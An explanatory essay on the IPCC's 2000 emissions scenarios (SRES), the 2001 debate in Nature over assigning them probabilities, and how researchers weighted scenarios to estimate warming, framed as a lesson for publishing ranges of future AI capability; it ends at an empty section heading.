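# Climate scenarios without probabilities, and what they teach about ranges of future AI capability

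## What emissions scenarios are and how the IPCC built its 2000 set

An emissions scenario describes one way the world's greenhouse gas emissions could develop over the coming decades, along with the population, economy and technology that would produce them. Climate scientists need scenarios because the temperature in 2100 depends partly on what people burn before then, which nobody can predict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up to assess climate research for governments, has supplied several sets. *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), an IPCC special report that researchers call SRES, contains forty scenarios. The panel called its main groups of scenarios equally sound and declined to say how likely any scenario was.

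International assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, and they too publish ranges, without probabilities, for what AI systems may be able to do by 2030. The climate scenarios have been in use for a quarter of a century, long enough to see what readers do with such a range.

Most of what the IPCC publishes assesses other people's research. Emissions scenarios have a distinct status, according to the book chapter *Scenarios* (2022), because the panel organized their development. It therefore had to decide for itself how to present them.

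### Scenarios, forecasts and baselines

The IPCC's *Glossary* for its sixth assessment defines a scenario as a plausible account of what could happen in the future, built on assumptions that fit together and do not contradict one another. A scenario is not a prediction or forecast, because it describes developments that could occur together, whether or not anyone expects them to. A projection is a model's output, conditional on assumptions of this kind. The plain-language *IPCC vocabulary* (2023) describes a climate projection as taking a climate model and assuming some future amount of human emissions. Modellers derive a scenario's numbers from a storyline, which is a narrative of social, economic and technical change.

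A subjective probability measures how strongly a person or group believes something will happen, given the evidence they have. Any probability for an emissions path is at least partly subjective, because nobody can run the twenty-first century many times and count the outcomes. A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome if a stated assumption holds. Wigley and Raper used both in their July 2001 paper, *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They treated the customary range for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide as a 90% interval, which was a subjective choice because the IPCC had stated no confidence interval for it. Their probabilities of warming are conditional because they assume no policies to limit climate change.

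Writers use "baseline" for different things. A no-policy baseline assumes no climate policy, so that the effects of policy can be measured against it. A current-policy case keeps today's policies in place and adds no new ones. The two would be the same if there were no climate policies, and they diverge as governments adopt them. Some readers also take "baseline" to mean the most likely future, partly because "business as usual" is used loosely for both a no-policy baseline and the expected course of events.

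The IPCC has not always kept these meanings separate. The IPCC (2014) glossary defined baseline scenarios as those with no mitigation measures beyond the ones already in force, legislated or planned, which is close to a current-policy case. But the same entry treated the term as interchangeable with "no policy scenario" and noted that much of the literature also equated it with business as usual. For a country that already has a carbon tax, the entry therefore yields two different baselines, with and without the tax. The entry added that baselines are counterfactual constructions and not intended as predictions.

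This sort of confusion predated SRES. The IPCC had published six scenarios in 1992, the IS92 set, and a 1995 review recommended that analysts run their climate models on all of them. But many studies used only one, IS92a, as their reference. The technical summary of SRES repeated the review's objection that being in the middle of the set for global carbon dioxide emissions did not make IS92a the most likely scenario. IS92a was also not central in other respects, such as some of its regional assumptions. SRES concluded that its own set contained no "best guess" or "business-as-usual" scenario.

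### The construction of SRES

The 1995 review also found that the IS92 scenarios covered too narrow a range of carbon per unit of energy, that none of them significantly closed the income gap between rich and poor countries, and that their rapid growth in sulphur emissions did not reflect recent clean-air laws. In September 1996, in Mexico City, the panel decided to commission a new set. The terms of reference ruled out any future policies aimed explicitly at climate change, so the scenarios could not include the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets. They also ruled out a single official model and an exclusive team of experts. The writing team had more than 50 people from 18 countries and was led by Nebojša Nakićenović of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria.

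The team began, according to the IPCC's *6.1. Introduction and Background*, by reviewing the published literature and assembling a database of more than 400 emissions scenarios. It then had to choose a few directions out of what the IPCC called an infinite number of possible futures, and wrote four storylines:

- **A1** is a world of very rapid economic growth, in which new and efficient technologies spread quickly and regional incomes converge. Population peaks in mid-century and falls to about 7 billion by 2100.
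- **A2** is a divided world of self-reliant regions. Income per person and technology advance more slowly, and population reaches 15 billion.
- **B1** has the population of A1, but its economy shifts towards services and information, with clean technology and global cooperation on environmental and social problems.
- **B2** relies on local solutions to those problems. Economic development is intermediate, and population reaches 10.4 billion.

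The authors split A1 further by energy technology, into a fossil-intensive group (A1FI), a predominantly non-fossil group (A1T) and a balanced one (A1B).

Six modelling teams turned these storylines into numbers using integrated assessment models, which simulate the energy system, the economy and land use and calculate the resulting emissions. The models included AIM, from Japan's National Institute of Environmental Studies, and IMAGE, from the Netherlands. Several teams quantified each of the four storylines, producing 40 scenarios in total. In 26 of these, the teams used common figures for population and economic output within each family, so the remaining differences came from the models and from assumptions about technology. Among the A1B scenarios with common figures, world population in 2050 is 8.7 billion in every run and output is between 164 and 181 trillion dollars, yet carbon dioxide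 emissions from fossil fuels range from 12.7 to 25.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

Forty scenarios were too many for most users. For each of the four families, the team picked as a "marker" the early run that best reflected the storyline, also considering the features of particular models. The panel released draft markers to climate modellers in 1998. When governments approved the summary in Kathmandu in March 2000, they merged two of the seven scenario groups, leaving six. The final report has one illustrative scenario for each group. Four are the markers, with the A1 marker representing the A1B group, and the other two represent A1FI and A1T.

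The glossary of the IPCC's *Working Group III* describes a marker as "not necessarily the median or mean scenario". The number of scenarios near a given value did not indicate how likely that value was, and the IPCC warned readers against inferring likelihood from it. The 40 scenarios also did not cover everything that could happen, because the team had left out the "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios at the edges of the literature.

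### From a storyline to tonnes of carbon dioxide

A sentence about rapid growth or clean technology has to become a quantity of gas. The IPCC's *3.1. Introduction* to the SRES chapter on driving forces organises the step with an equation known as the Kaya identity:

CO2 emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO2 ÷ energy)

GDP (gross domestic product) here means world income. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by arithmetic and predicts nothing. It is useful for showing where an assumption enters and for splitting up a trend, because the growth rates of the four factors approximately add. Energy-related emissions have grown by about 1.7% a year since the middle of the nineteenth century. Over that period, population grew by 1% a year and income per person by 2%, while energy per unit of income fell by 1% and carbon per unit of energy by 0.3%.

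Two of the illustrative scenarios show how much can depend on a single factor. The ratios below come from the IPCC's published totals for each scenario, converted from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide (one tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide).

| Factor | 1990 | A1FI in 2100 | A1T in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 5.3 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Income per person (1990 US dollars) | 4,000 | 74,000 | 79,000 |
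| Primary energy per dollar (megajoules) | 16.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| CO2 per gigajoule of energy (kilograms) | 63 | 54 | 8 |
| Fossil-fuel CO2 per year (billion tonnes) | 22 | 111 | 16 |

The two worlds have similar populations, incomes and energy use, but one emits seven times as much as the other. Nearly all of the difference comes from the carbon content of the energy. Very different worlds can also have similar emissions. A2 emits 106 billion tonnes in 2100, almost as much as A1FI, but has twice as many people and little more than a fifth of the income per person.

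All of these scenarios assume no climate policy, yet A1T and B1 both end the century with lower fossil-fuel emissions than in 1990. The absence of climate policy therefore does not imply a high-emissions future, or any other particular future. Across all 40 scenarios, fossil-fuel emissions in 2100 range from 3.3 to 36.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

The IPCC cautioned that the identity's four factors are neither fundamental driving forces nor generally independent of one another. Birth rates, for instance, depend on education and income, and long-run income depends on technology. A storyline helps keep the four assumptions compatible. Mixing scenarios could make them incompatible, so the panel told users not to combine the population of one scenario with the economic growth of another. The links between the factors are also poorly understood, which was one of the panel's reasons for not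 assigning probabilities.

### From emissions to a range of temperatures

*Climate Change 2001* (IPCC, 2001) describes how emissions alter the concentration of gases and particles in the atmosphere, which changes the radiative forcing and therefore the temperature. Radiative forcing is the change that something such as added carbon dioxide makes to the balance between the energy entering and leaving the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. A positive forcing causes heat to accumulate. Later scenarios include the approximate forcing for 2100 in their names. For example, SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth of a set of socio-economic pathways with a forcing of about 8.5 watts per square metre, according to the IPCC's *Glossary* for the sixth synthesis report.

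How much a given forcing warms the planet is a separate question, and climate models disagreed on it. The usual measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. By the 2001 assessment, the most complex models had been run on at most the four draft marker scenarios. The IPCC's Working Group I, which covers physical science, therefore used a simple climate model and tuned it to imitate seven complex ones, whose sensitivities ranged from 1.7 to 4.2°C. It could run the simple model on the 35 of the 40 scenarios that had complete emissions data.

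They built their range for warming between 1990 and 2100 in stages. The six illustrative scenarios gave 2.0 to 4.5°C with the average response of the seven models. Replacing the average with the least and most sensitive models widened this to 1.4 to 5.6°C. Adding the rest of the 35 scenarios raised the upper end, giving the published range of 1.4 to 5.8°C.

The lower end thus combines low emissions with an insensitive climate, and the upper end combines high emissions with a sensitive one. By 2100, results for a single scenario varied across models about as much as results from a single model varied across scenarios. Uncertainty about what people would do and uncertainty about how the climate would respond therefore contributed about equally to the range. Better physics could reduce only the uncertainty about the climate, and a reader who saw just the two end points could not tell how much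 of the range came from each source.

Warming could fall outside this range. The calculation left out uncertainty about the forcing, and including another complex model, which was more sensitive than the seven used, would have raised the top of the range by several degrees. The IPCC (2007) later called this way of building the range "pragmatic".

The range was also higher than its predecessor. The IPCC's 2001 summary for policymakers (in the section *Human influences will continue to change atmospheric composition throughout the 21st century*) gives about 1.0 to 3.5°C for the earlier IS92 scenarios and attributes the increase mainly to lower projected emissions of sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that cools the climate. The increase did not reflect a judgement that heavy fossil fuel use had become more probable.

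Three generations of scenarios have followed SRES. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) traces the sequence up to the set for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments.

| Scenario set | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SRES | 2000 | Futures without climate policy, for the IPCC's 2001 and 2007 assessments |
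| RCP (Representative Concentration Pathways) | Early 2010s | Emissions and concentration pathways with no fixed socio-economic story, for the fifth assessment |
| SSP (Shared Socio-economic Pathways) | 2015–17 | Emissions paths linked to five socio-economic storylines, for the sixth assessment |
| CMIP7 scenarios | 2026 | Futures in which current policies continue, strengthen or weaken, for the seventh assessment |

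## The 2001 dispute over giving the scenarios probabilities

The IPCC's 2001 assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 but, as Knutti (2008) notes, gave no likelihood distribution or confidence level for that range. Readers could not tell whether the top of the range was about as likely as the middle or much less so. Part of the reason was that calculating the overall probability of a given warming requires some probability for the emissions that cause it, and the SRES authors had declined to give one. They and their critics argued about that decision in the journal *Nature* between May and September 2001.

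### The exchange in *Nature*

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, began the exchange. He and Richard Moss had written the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty, which encouraged contributors to the 2001 assessment to quantify their uncertainty where they could. By his own account, he also urged the SRES team to assign subjective probabilities to their scenarios, but they declined. Schneider then made the case publicly in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it.

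His title alludes to the 1992 UN climate convention, whose members agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Schneider thought this required the political process to decide how much harm counts as dangerous, since that depends on values, and scientists to assess how probable the harm is under each available policy.

Two SRES authors answered in July, including Nakicenovic, who had led the writing team. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) wanted scientists to "research all the potential outcomes, not try to guess which is likeliest". In September three Australian scientists, Barrie Pittock, Roger Jones and Chris Mitchell, sided with Schneider in a letter titled "Probabilities will help us plan for climate change".

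The argument continued in the journal *Climatic Change*. *Agency and the Assignment of Probabilities to Greenhouse Emissions Scenarios* (Risbey, 2004) cited all three *Nature* pieces. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) made a fuller case against relying on expert probabilities. The IPCC cited both sides in its 2007 assessment and called the weighting of future outcomes "a matter of considerable debate".

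### The case for stating odds

Analysts commonly define risk as the probability of an outcome multiplied by its consequence. A flood that has a 1% chance in any year and would cost 10 billion dollars carries an expected loss of 100 million dollars a year. A government that knows the cost of the flood but not its probability cannot tell whether a sea wall costing 50 million dollars a year is worth building.

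*Describing Scientific Uncertainties in Climate Change to Support Analysis of Risk* (Manning, Petit and colleagues, 2004), an IPCC workshop report, applies the same definition to climate change. It plots the probability of each amount of change, the damage it would do, and the product of the two. Where damage grows with the amount of change, the product peaks at a larger change than the probability does. The most likely outcome is then a poor guide to the risk, so a planner needs the whole distribution.

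Schneider also argued that if experts did not assign probabilities, policymakers would assign their own, because they cannot act on a range without some idea of which parts of it to take seriously. He accepted that any probability about the future is partly subjective. But policymakers would make these judgements without the techniques that specialists have developed for controlling known biases, such as anchoring, in which a starting figure has too much influence on the final estimate.

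Lempert and colleagues doubted that published odds would prevent this, because they thought decision-makers find an expert's probabilities most credible when those probabilities suit their own values and priorities. This is probably true, and it is a reason to expect less from published odds. It is a weaker reason to withhold them, because a reader without an expert's figure can choose a convenient one even more easily.

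Schneider illustrated the problem with a threshold of 3.5°C of warming. In a 2003 version, he combined each of two SRES scenarios, the fossil-intensive A1FI and the predominantly non-fossil A1T, with a low, a middle and a high climate sensitivity. These were the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a distribution by Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger, who had used a simple climate model to simulate the temperature changes observed since 1856. Warming was similar in the two scenarios for several decades but diverged after the middle of the century. A1FI passed 3.5°C before 2100 with both the middle and the high sensitivity, and its temperatures were still rising in 2100, while those of A1T were levelling off.

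Because the middle sensitivity is the median, A1FI has at least an even chance of crossing the threshold. The overall chance depends on how likely A1FI is, so readers who have the same scenarios and accept the same climate science can reach different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of crossing is 60% under A1FI and 10% under A1T, and that no other future is possible. A reader who weights the two equally gets an overall chance of 35%. A reader who gives A1FI a weight of 20% gets an overall chance of 20%, and one who gives it a weight of 80% gets 50%.

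A reader could also ignore the scenarios and spread the probability evenly over the published range. This gives a 52% chance of warming above 3.5°C, because 2.3 of the range's 4.4 degrees lie above that threshold, and a 20% chance of warming above 4.9°C. Wigley and Raper instead assigned distributions to the inputs, and put 90% of the probability between 1.7 and 4.9°C. If the remaining 10% is split equally between the two ends, the chance of warming above 4.9°C is 5%, a quarter of what the even spread gives.

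The difference arises because an extreme result usually needs several extreme inputs at once. If one future in ten has very high emissions, one in ten has a very sensitive climate, and the two are independent, then only one future in a hundred has both. But Wigley and Raper also needed weights for the emissions scenarios, which the IPCC had not provided.

### Human choice

The SRES authors objected to assigning probabilities partly because emissions depend on what people decide. *Agreeing to disagree* (Swart, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008) explains this difficulty by distinguishing causal systems, such as the atmosphere, where the past determines the future, from intentional systems, where goals for the distant future can influence what people do now. An expert who tells a government that high emissions are probable is therefore partly predicting what that government will decide.

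This is a good objection to an unconditional probability, which combines the effect of each policy with the chance that the world adopts it:

P(high emissions) = Σ P(high emissions | policy) × P(policy)

The sum runs over all the policies that the world might adopt. A government choosing its own policy has little use for an expert's estimate of the second factor, the probability of each policy, because it is deciding which policy to adopt. To compare its options, it does need the first factor, the probability of an outcome given a policy. The outcome's dependence on choice does not rule out this conditional probability.

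SRES had already set a condition of this kind by excluding climate policy from every scenario. In 2003 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, where Nakicenovic worked, published population and emissions projections with probabilities conditional on a storyline.

Some users need the second factor as well. A city planning a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions, so other countries' choices are another uncertainty it faces. People do forecast choices, and Swart and colleagues note that social scientists often start by assuming that people will choose what they think is best. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan lists key decision-makers' choices among the sources of uncertainty about future energy use, along with random physical processes and new technology. He does not treat choices as a separate category that can't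 be given probabilities.

A published forecast may also change the behaviour it describes, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. If governments read that high emissions are 80% likely, some may act to prevent them. Berkhout, in *Global-Change Scenarios*, a set of reviewers' comments on a draft US government report, argued that reflexivity, innovation and poorly defined social causes might make it hard to justify attaching probability distributions to socio-economic scenarios. The report's authors agreed that these problems made the task harder, but not that they made every attempt inappropriate.

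Their reply is strongest for conditional probabilities. If experts estimate the chance of high emissions assuming no new policy, and governments respond by adopting one, that does not show the estimate was wrong. The reply is weaker when a city wants an unconditional figure, because the experts would then have to predict the response to their own forecast.

### Thin evidence and linked variables

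The SRES team also argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, which social variables lack. If probability means long-run frequency, as frequentists hold, an emissions path has no probability. But Schneider was asking for subjective probabilities, which people can assign to events that happen only once.

Taken strictly, the objection would also rule out probabilities for much of climate science, because nobody can double the carbon dioxide in the Earth's atmosphere many times and record the results. Swart and colleagues describe climate science as largely observational and short of some critical data. Researchers were nevertheless deriving probability distributions for climate sensitivity from models and the temperature record. The difference between climate sensitivity and future emissions is therefore one of degree, in the amount and quality of the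 evidence.

Manning and colleagues report that knowledge for assessing socio-economic uncertainty was limited, and that very little literature supported estimates of uncertainty in future emissions or their drivers. Energy forecasters also have a poor record. Morgan thinks nobody could plausibly claim to predict US oil or gas prices to within 50% even twenty years ahead. He also describes how the US Energy Information Administration repeatedly revised its projection of when China's energy consumption would exceed that of the United States, each time to an earlier date, and China passed the United States even earlier than projected.

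Historical trends are only a limited guide. Lempert and colleagues pointed out that the twentieth century differed in important ways from the nineteenth, and that decision-makers might reasonably expect the twenty-first to differ from the twentieth. They thought it could be unwise to base policy on probability distributions that analysts had built from models and subjective estimates of the inputs.

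Poor forecasts are a reason to use wide distributions, but less clearly a reason to use none. Morgan suggests comparing past official forecasts with what happened, and using the errors to put uncertainty bounds on new forecasts for the next few decades. For longer periods, he recommends using progressively simpler models, and eventually only bounds based on first principles such as conservation laws.

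Economists had estimated probabilities for emissions well before SRES. In the early 1980s, Nordhaus and Yohe built a simple emissions model for *Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, identified the most important uncertain variables, and estimated a best guess and the uncertainty around it.

The SRES authors also objected that the variables depend on one another, and calculations of this kind have to deal with that. A computer that draws population, income and technology independently will produce some incoherent worlds. It might, for example, combine A2's 15 billion people with A1FI's income per person, energy use per dollar and carbon per unit of energy. World income in 2100 would then be about 1,100 trillion dollars, and fossil-fuel emissions would be about 235 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 111 billion in A1FI. But in A2, the large population goes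 together with slow growth in income per person.

Analysts can avoid such combinations by making the distribution for one variable depend on the value of another. The 2004 workshop proposed considering probability distributions for the drivers of emissions and accounting for these links. But analysts then need to know the links. Lempert and colleagues use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the right model, the probabilities of its inputs and how those inputs depend on one another, or the values by which to rank the results. They consider future emissions such a case. Analysts can therefore still construct a distribution for interdependent variables, but they must make another judgement for each link, often with little evidence.

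The request for "the probability of a scenario" was also badly posed. A scenario's emissions are a single line on a graph, and the world has practically no chance of following that exact line for a century. Morgan observes that probabilities can be assigned to regions of possible outcomes but not to lines. "How likely is A1FI?" therefore has no useful answer, whereas an expert could at least try to estimate the probability that emissions in 2100 will exceed 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The SRES authors could have given probabilities for ranges of emissions like this one while still refusing to give them for individual scenarios.

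### Whether a "most likely" case crowds out the rest

The SRES team feared that if one scenario were called "most likely", people would stop examining the others. The fear was reasonable, since many analysts had used only IS92a, the middle scenario of the 1992 set. But IS92a had no probability attached, so withholding probabilities had not prevented this behaviour.

A distribution is also different from a best guess. If experts gave the middle of the range a 60% chance and the top a 10% chance, a planner would still have a reason to prepare for the top, particularly if the damage there would be severe. Manning and colleagues say that a most likely outcome is not enough if less likely ones have greater consequences.

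Lempert and colleagues worried more generally that decision-makers tend to take any probability distribution as a true measure of how likely events are, even when it summarises little more than opinion. They called this the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", a phrase from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. The harm is greater because experts routinely underestimate uncertainty, which makes their distributions too narrow. Lempert and colleagues cited Andronova and Schlesinger's distribution for climate sensitivity, which was much wider than the IPCC's customary range. They added that analysts who see their job as reducing uncertainty may concentrate on the parts of a problem that they can measure precisely.

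There was a real risk that probability distributions for emissions would be too narrow and that readers would trust them too much. Whether that risk justified leaving probabilities out depends on how readers use scenarios without them, and in 2001 neither side had tested how policymakers responded to scenarios with and without probabilities.

SRES still made judgements of likelihood, although it refused to publish any. It left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, and the 40 it did publish were supposed to be plausible. Calling one future plausible and leaving another out is a rough judgement about likelihood, unless the second was left out for some other reason, such as a lack of interest to users. SRES told readers little about where it drew the line, so a future with a 2% chance might have been on either side.

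SRES made a less demanding judgement than the one Schneider wanted. A person can reasonably believe that two futures both deserve attention without being able to say that one is twice as likely as the other. Swart and colleagues discuss imprecise probabilities, which allow an expert to say, for example, that the chance of something is between 5% and 40%. Such ranges would have given readers more information than SRES did, while implying less knowledge than a single figure would.

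Lempert and colleagues prefer a method that starts from a policy and looks for the futures in which it would fail. They acknowledge that this method also relies on judgement, because the analyst still chooses the models, the range of each input and the policies to compare. They call it in many respects more subjective than a method based on probabilities, because its users must decide explicitly which futures to remain vulnerable to. But they argue that it may be more useful to decision-makers when uncertainty is deep.

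### Storylines and overconfidence

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith criticised the scenarios in 2008 on psychological grounds. They argued that detailed storylines without probabilities are more likely to narrow people's view of the future than to widen it, making people overconfident and leading them to underestimate the range of possible outcomes. Storylines are usually defended as a way to widen that view.

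A storyline describes several things that all have to happen, so every added detail makes it less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. If rapid economic growth has a 50% chance, and continued reliance on fossil fuels has a 40% chance given rapid growth, the two together have a 20% chance. Yet to most people, a story seems more probable as it gains detail. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the error of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of the events alone. Professionals can make related errors. Trial lawyers, for example, have assigned higher probabilities to possible outcomes of a case when they read more detailed descriptions of them.

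Detail also makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same result. A reader who knows A1FI well may come to think that very high emissions result from rapid growth in a converging world. A2 reaches almost the same emissions in 2100 with slow growth and twice the population, and there are presumably other routes that nobody has written a storyline for. The probability of very high emissions is the sum of the probabilities of all these routes, so a reader who considers only the familiar ones will tend to underestimate it, and may also overestimate the probability of A1FI itself.

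Morgan and Keith drew on general research into judgement under uncertainty and on past energy projections, which had been systematically overconfident. Those findings come from other settings, and people reading SRES might behave differently. Seeing four contrasting storylines side by side could remind them of alternatives that a single storyline would hide. Still, Morgan and Keith's argument means it can't simply be assumed, as SRES did, that leaving out probabilities will by itself keep people's minds open.

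Adding probabilities to the same storylines would not necessarily solve the problem. A percentage beside A1FI would still direct attention to one detailed path, and readers might remember the story and forget the number. Morgan and Keith instead proposed projections designed for the needs of particular decision-makers. This advice is compatible with Morgan's point about regions. Someone deciding on a power station might need to know the chance that a carbon price will exceed some level, but would not need a complete account of the world in 2100.

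### Likelihood language for the climate only

The IPCC was already using probabilities elsewhere. In the 2001 assessment, its first working group, on physical science, used words that stood for ranges of probability. The second, on the effects of climate change, mostly stated levels of confidence. The third, on ways of limiting emissions, was made up mainly of economists and other social scientists and hardly used Moss and Schneider's guidance.

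In May 2004, 79 experts met at Maynooth in Ireland to prepare a more consistent approach for the next assessment. They distinguished likelihood from confidence, which the 2001 assessment had sometimes confused. Likelihood is the chance of a defined outcome. Confidence is how strongly scientists believe that their models or analyses are accurate, given the amount of evidence and how far they agree on it. For example, a person can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might have very little confidence in a 50% estimate about emissions in 2100.

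The distinction would have allowed the IPCC to publish a tentative probability for emissions and label it as such. The workshop's participants instead agreed that authors should show probability distributions only where they had high confidence in the underlying science, a standard that socio-economic projections could not easily meet. They saw room for more research on the probabilities of socio-economic scenarios. For the third working group's uncertainties about costs and future emissions, the workshop report suggested describing how variables were defined and where the methods were limited, instead of using likelihood or confidence terms. The report's conclusions did not bind the IPCC, which had not formally reviewed them.

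In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was "likely" (a 66 to 90% chance) to be between 2 and 4.5°C and "very likely" (90 to 99%) to be above 1.5°C. The first judgment implies a 10 to 34% chance that the true value lies outside the range. The IPCC divided this equally between the two ends, giving a 5 to 17% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. A planner could use that figure, although the IPCC added that the shape of the distribution above 4.5°C, the part that mattered most for managing risk, was very uncertain.

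The third working group adopted a common qualitative approach for the same assessment. Swart and colleagues, three of whom had contributed to that group's report, thought that human choice and the kind of evidence available justified the difference between the groups. They wanted all the groups to share a vocabulary for levels of confidence and probability, but thought that holding every author to one philosophical view of uncertainty would make it harder to describe the different kinds properly. A team from across the working groups revised the guidance again in 2010 for the fifth assessment, and kept likelihood separate from confidence.

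The emissions scenarios themselves still had no probabilities. In 2007 the IPCC compared five methods of calculating probability distributions for warming and presented the results separately for the scenarios B1, A1B and A2. Readers could look up the chance of a given amount of warming if the world followed A2, but had to judge for themselves how likely the world was to follow it. Users of the CMIP7 scenarios published in 2026 still have to make that judgment.

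## How users weight scenarios that come without probabilities

Anyone who wanted a single probability of warming from the SRES scenarios had to weight them. Several researchers did so between 2000 and 2003, and the simplest method was to treat the scenarios as equally likely. Brian O'Neill, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, assigned probabilities only to outcomes within a storyline. A group at MIT set the scenarios aside and used the economic causes of emissions to estimate how likely different emissions levels were.

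### Equal weights for 35 scenarios

In their July 2001 paper, Wigley and Raper considered five sources of uncertainty. The two largest were future emissions and climate sensitivity. The others were the cooling effect of airborne particles, how fast the ocean carries heat downwards, and the carbon cycle, which determines how much carbon dioxide stays in the air.

Wigley and Raper needed a probability distribution for each source of uncertainty. For the four physical factors, they could draw on published ranges. For example, they gave climate sensitivity a median of 2.6°C, the median of the seven complex models behind the IPCC's projections. For emissions, they had only the statement in SRES that no scenario was the most likely, so they assumed that all 35 scenarios with complete data were equally likely.

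A panel that declines to say which of two scenarios is more likely has not judged them equally likely. Webster, Forest and colleagues made this point in *Uncertainty Analysis of Climate Change and Policy Response* (2002), noting that the IPCC had never intended users to treat its scenarios as equally likely.

Wigley and Raper then cut the distribution for climate sensitivity into 25 slices of equal probability, and the other three physical distributions into five slices each. They took the middle value of each slice and ran a simple climate model for every combination of one value from each distribution with one of the 35 scenarios, which required 35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 runs. Since every combination has the same probability, the chance of passing a given temperature is the share of runs that pass it.

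Wigley and Raper's 90% interval for warming between 1990 and 2100 was 1.7 to 4.9°C. They put the chance of warming above 3.1°C at 50%, above 3.8°C at 25%, and above 5.8°C, the top of the IPCC's range, at 0.6%. The last figure was so low partly because they had corrected an error in the IPCC's formula for ozone in the lower atmosphere, and the correction lowered the highest projections by up to 0.2°C.

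They also tested how much the shape of the climate sensitivity distribution mattered. When they made every value between two limits equally likely, the median warming rose from 3.0 to 3.2°C and the 95th percentile from 4.7 to 4.9°C, with the other physical factors held fixed. They reported no similar test of the emissions weights, although emissions contributed as much to the range as climate sensitivity did.

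They did say that the assumption of equal likelihood "warrants further investigation", and gave two reasons why the highest scenarios might overstate the warming. Governments would probably act against ozone pollution to protect health, which could reduce the forcing in those scenarios by up to 1 watt per square metre. Climate change might also slow the economic growth that the scenarios assume, though that would not necessarily lower emissions. Their interval could also be too narrow, because SRES had left out some possibilities.

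### Why equal weights are not neutral

In philosophy, the principle of indifference is the rule that every possibility gets the same probability when there is no reason to prefer one. The resulting probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, and a user can divide the SRES scenarios in several ways.

Three of the six illustrative scenarios belong to family A1. A user who weights the six scenarios equally gives A1 a probability of 1/2, while one who weights the four families equally gives it 1/4. If the second user splits that 1/4 evenly among A1's three scenarios, the fossil-intensive A1FI gets a probability of 1/12 instead of 1/6. A user who uses only the four marker scenarios gives A1FI no weight, because the A1 marker represents the balanced group, A1B.

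When governments approved the summary, they made a late editorial change that reduced the number of scenario groups from seven to six by merging two fossil-intensive versions of A1. Equal weights on the original seven groups would have given fossil-intensive A1 a probability of 2/7 instead of 1/6.

Suppose the chance of passing some warming threshold by 2100 is 60% in A1FI, 40% in A2, 20% in A1B, 15% in B2, 10% in A1T and 5% in B1. These figures are invented, although A1FI and A2 have the highest emissions in 2100. The table shows the result under each of the four weighting rules, with each of the two merged groups given the same 60% chance as A1FI.

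| What receives equal weight | Weight on A1 | Weight on fossil-intensive A1 | Chance of passing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven original groups | 57% | 29% | 30% |
| The six illustrative scenarios | 50% | 17% | 25% |
| The four families | 25% | 8% | 22.5% |
| The four markers | 25% | 0% | 20% |

The user claims the same ignorance about emissions in every row, but the chance of passing the threshold is 1.5 times as high in the first row as in the last.

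Giving equal weight to families instead of scenarios halves the weight on A1FI but raises the weight on A2, the scenario second most likely to pass the threshold, from 1/6 to 1/4. The overall chance of passing the threshold therefore falls by less than half. It would halve if the threshold were so high that only A1FI could pass it. The weighting also changes how much of the danger appears to come from A1FI, which accounts for 40% of the chance of passing the threshold when scenarios have equal weight, but only 22% when families do.

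If all 40 scenarios get equal weight, a storyline's weight depends on how many scenarios the modelling teams produced for it. A2 has six, so it gets 15%, but it would get 25% if each storyline counted equally. Webster and colleagues point out that counting scenarios in the wider literature has the same defect, because many analysts reuse a convenient reference scenario.

The problem also arises with climate models. *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios* (New and Hulme, 2000) estimated changes in British temperature and rainfall by giving equal weight to each of four draft SRES markers and equal weight to each of 14 simulations by complex climate models. Eight of those simulations came from one British model, which therefore received 57% of the weight among the simulations.

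New and Hulme tested their emissions weights by giving each scenario all of the weight in turn. The results for the 2020s hardly changed, because emissions paths take decades to diverge and part of the warming comes from gases already in the air. The differences were larger by the 2080s. Equal weighting is therefore a fairly safe shortcut for planning 25 years ahead, but not for questions about the end of the century.

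Dessai and Hulme (2001), in *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios*, gave equal weight to 24 scenarios. They took the same four draft markers and wrote six versions of each, one without climate policy and five with emissions cuts that began with the Kyoto Protocol. They drew 25,000 random combinations of scenario, climate sensitivity and carbon uptake by land. Equal weights put five sixths of the probability on futures with climate policy only because five of the six versions included it.

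Dessai and Hulme's separate results for each world and policy avoid this problem and are more useful. In A2, cutting emissions could reduce warming by almost 2°C, whereas in B1 it made little difference. They acknowledged that including A1FI and A1T, which the IPCC added after the drafts, would probably have flattened their overall distribution. They suggested that members of focus groups could assign their own probabilities to the SRES worlds and see what warming followed, which would make their weights visible, though not more accurate.

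### Probabilities within a storyline

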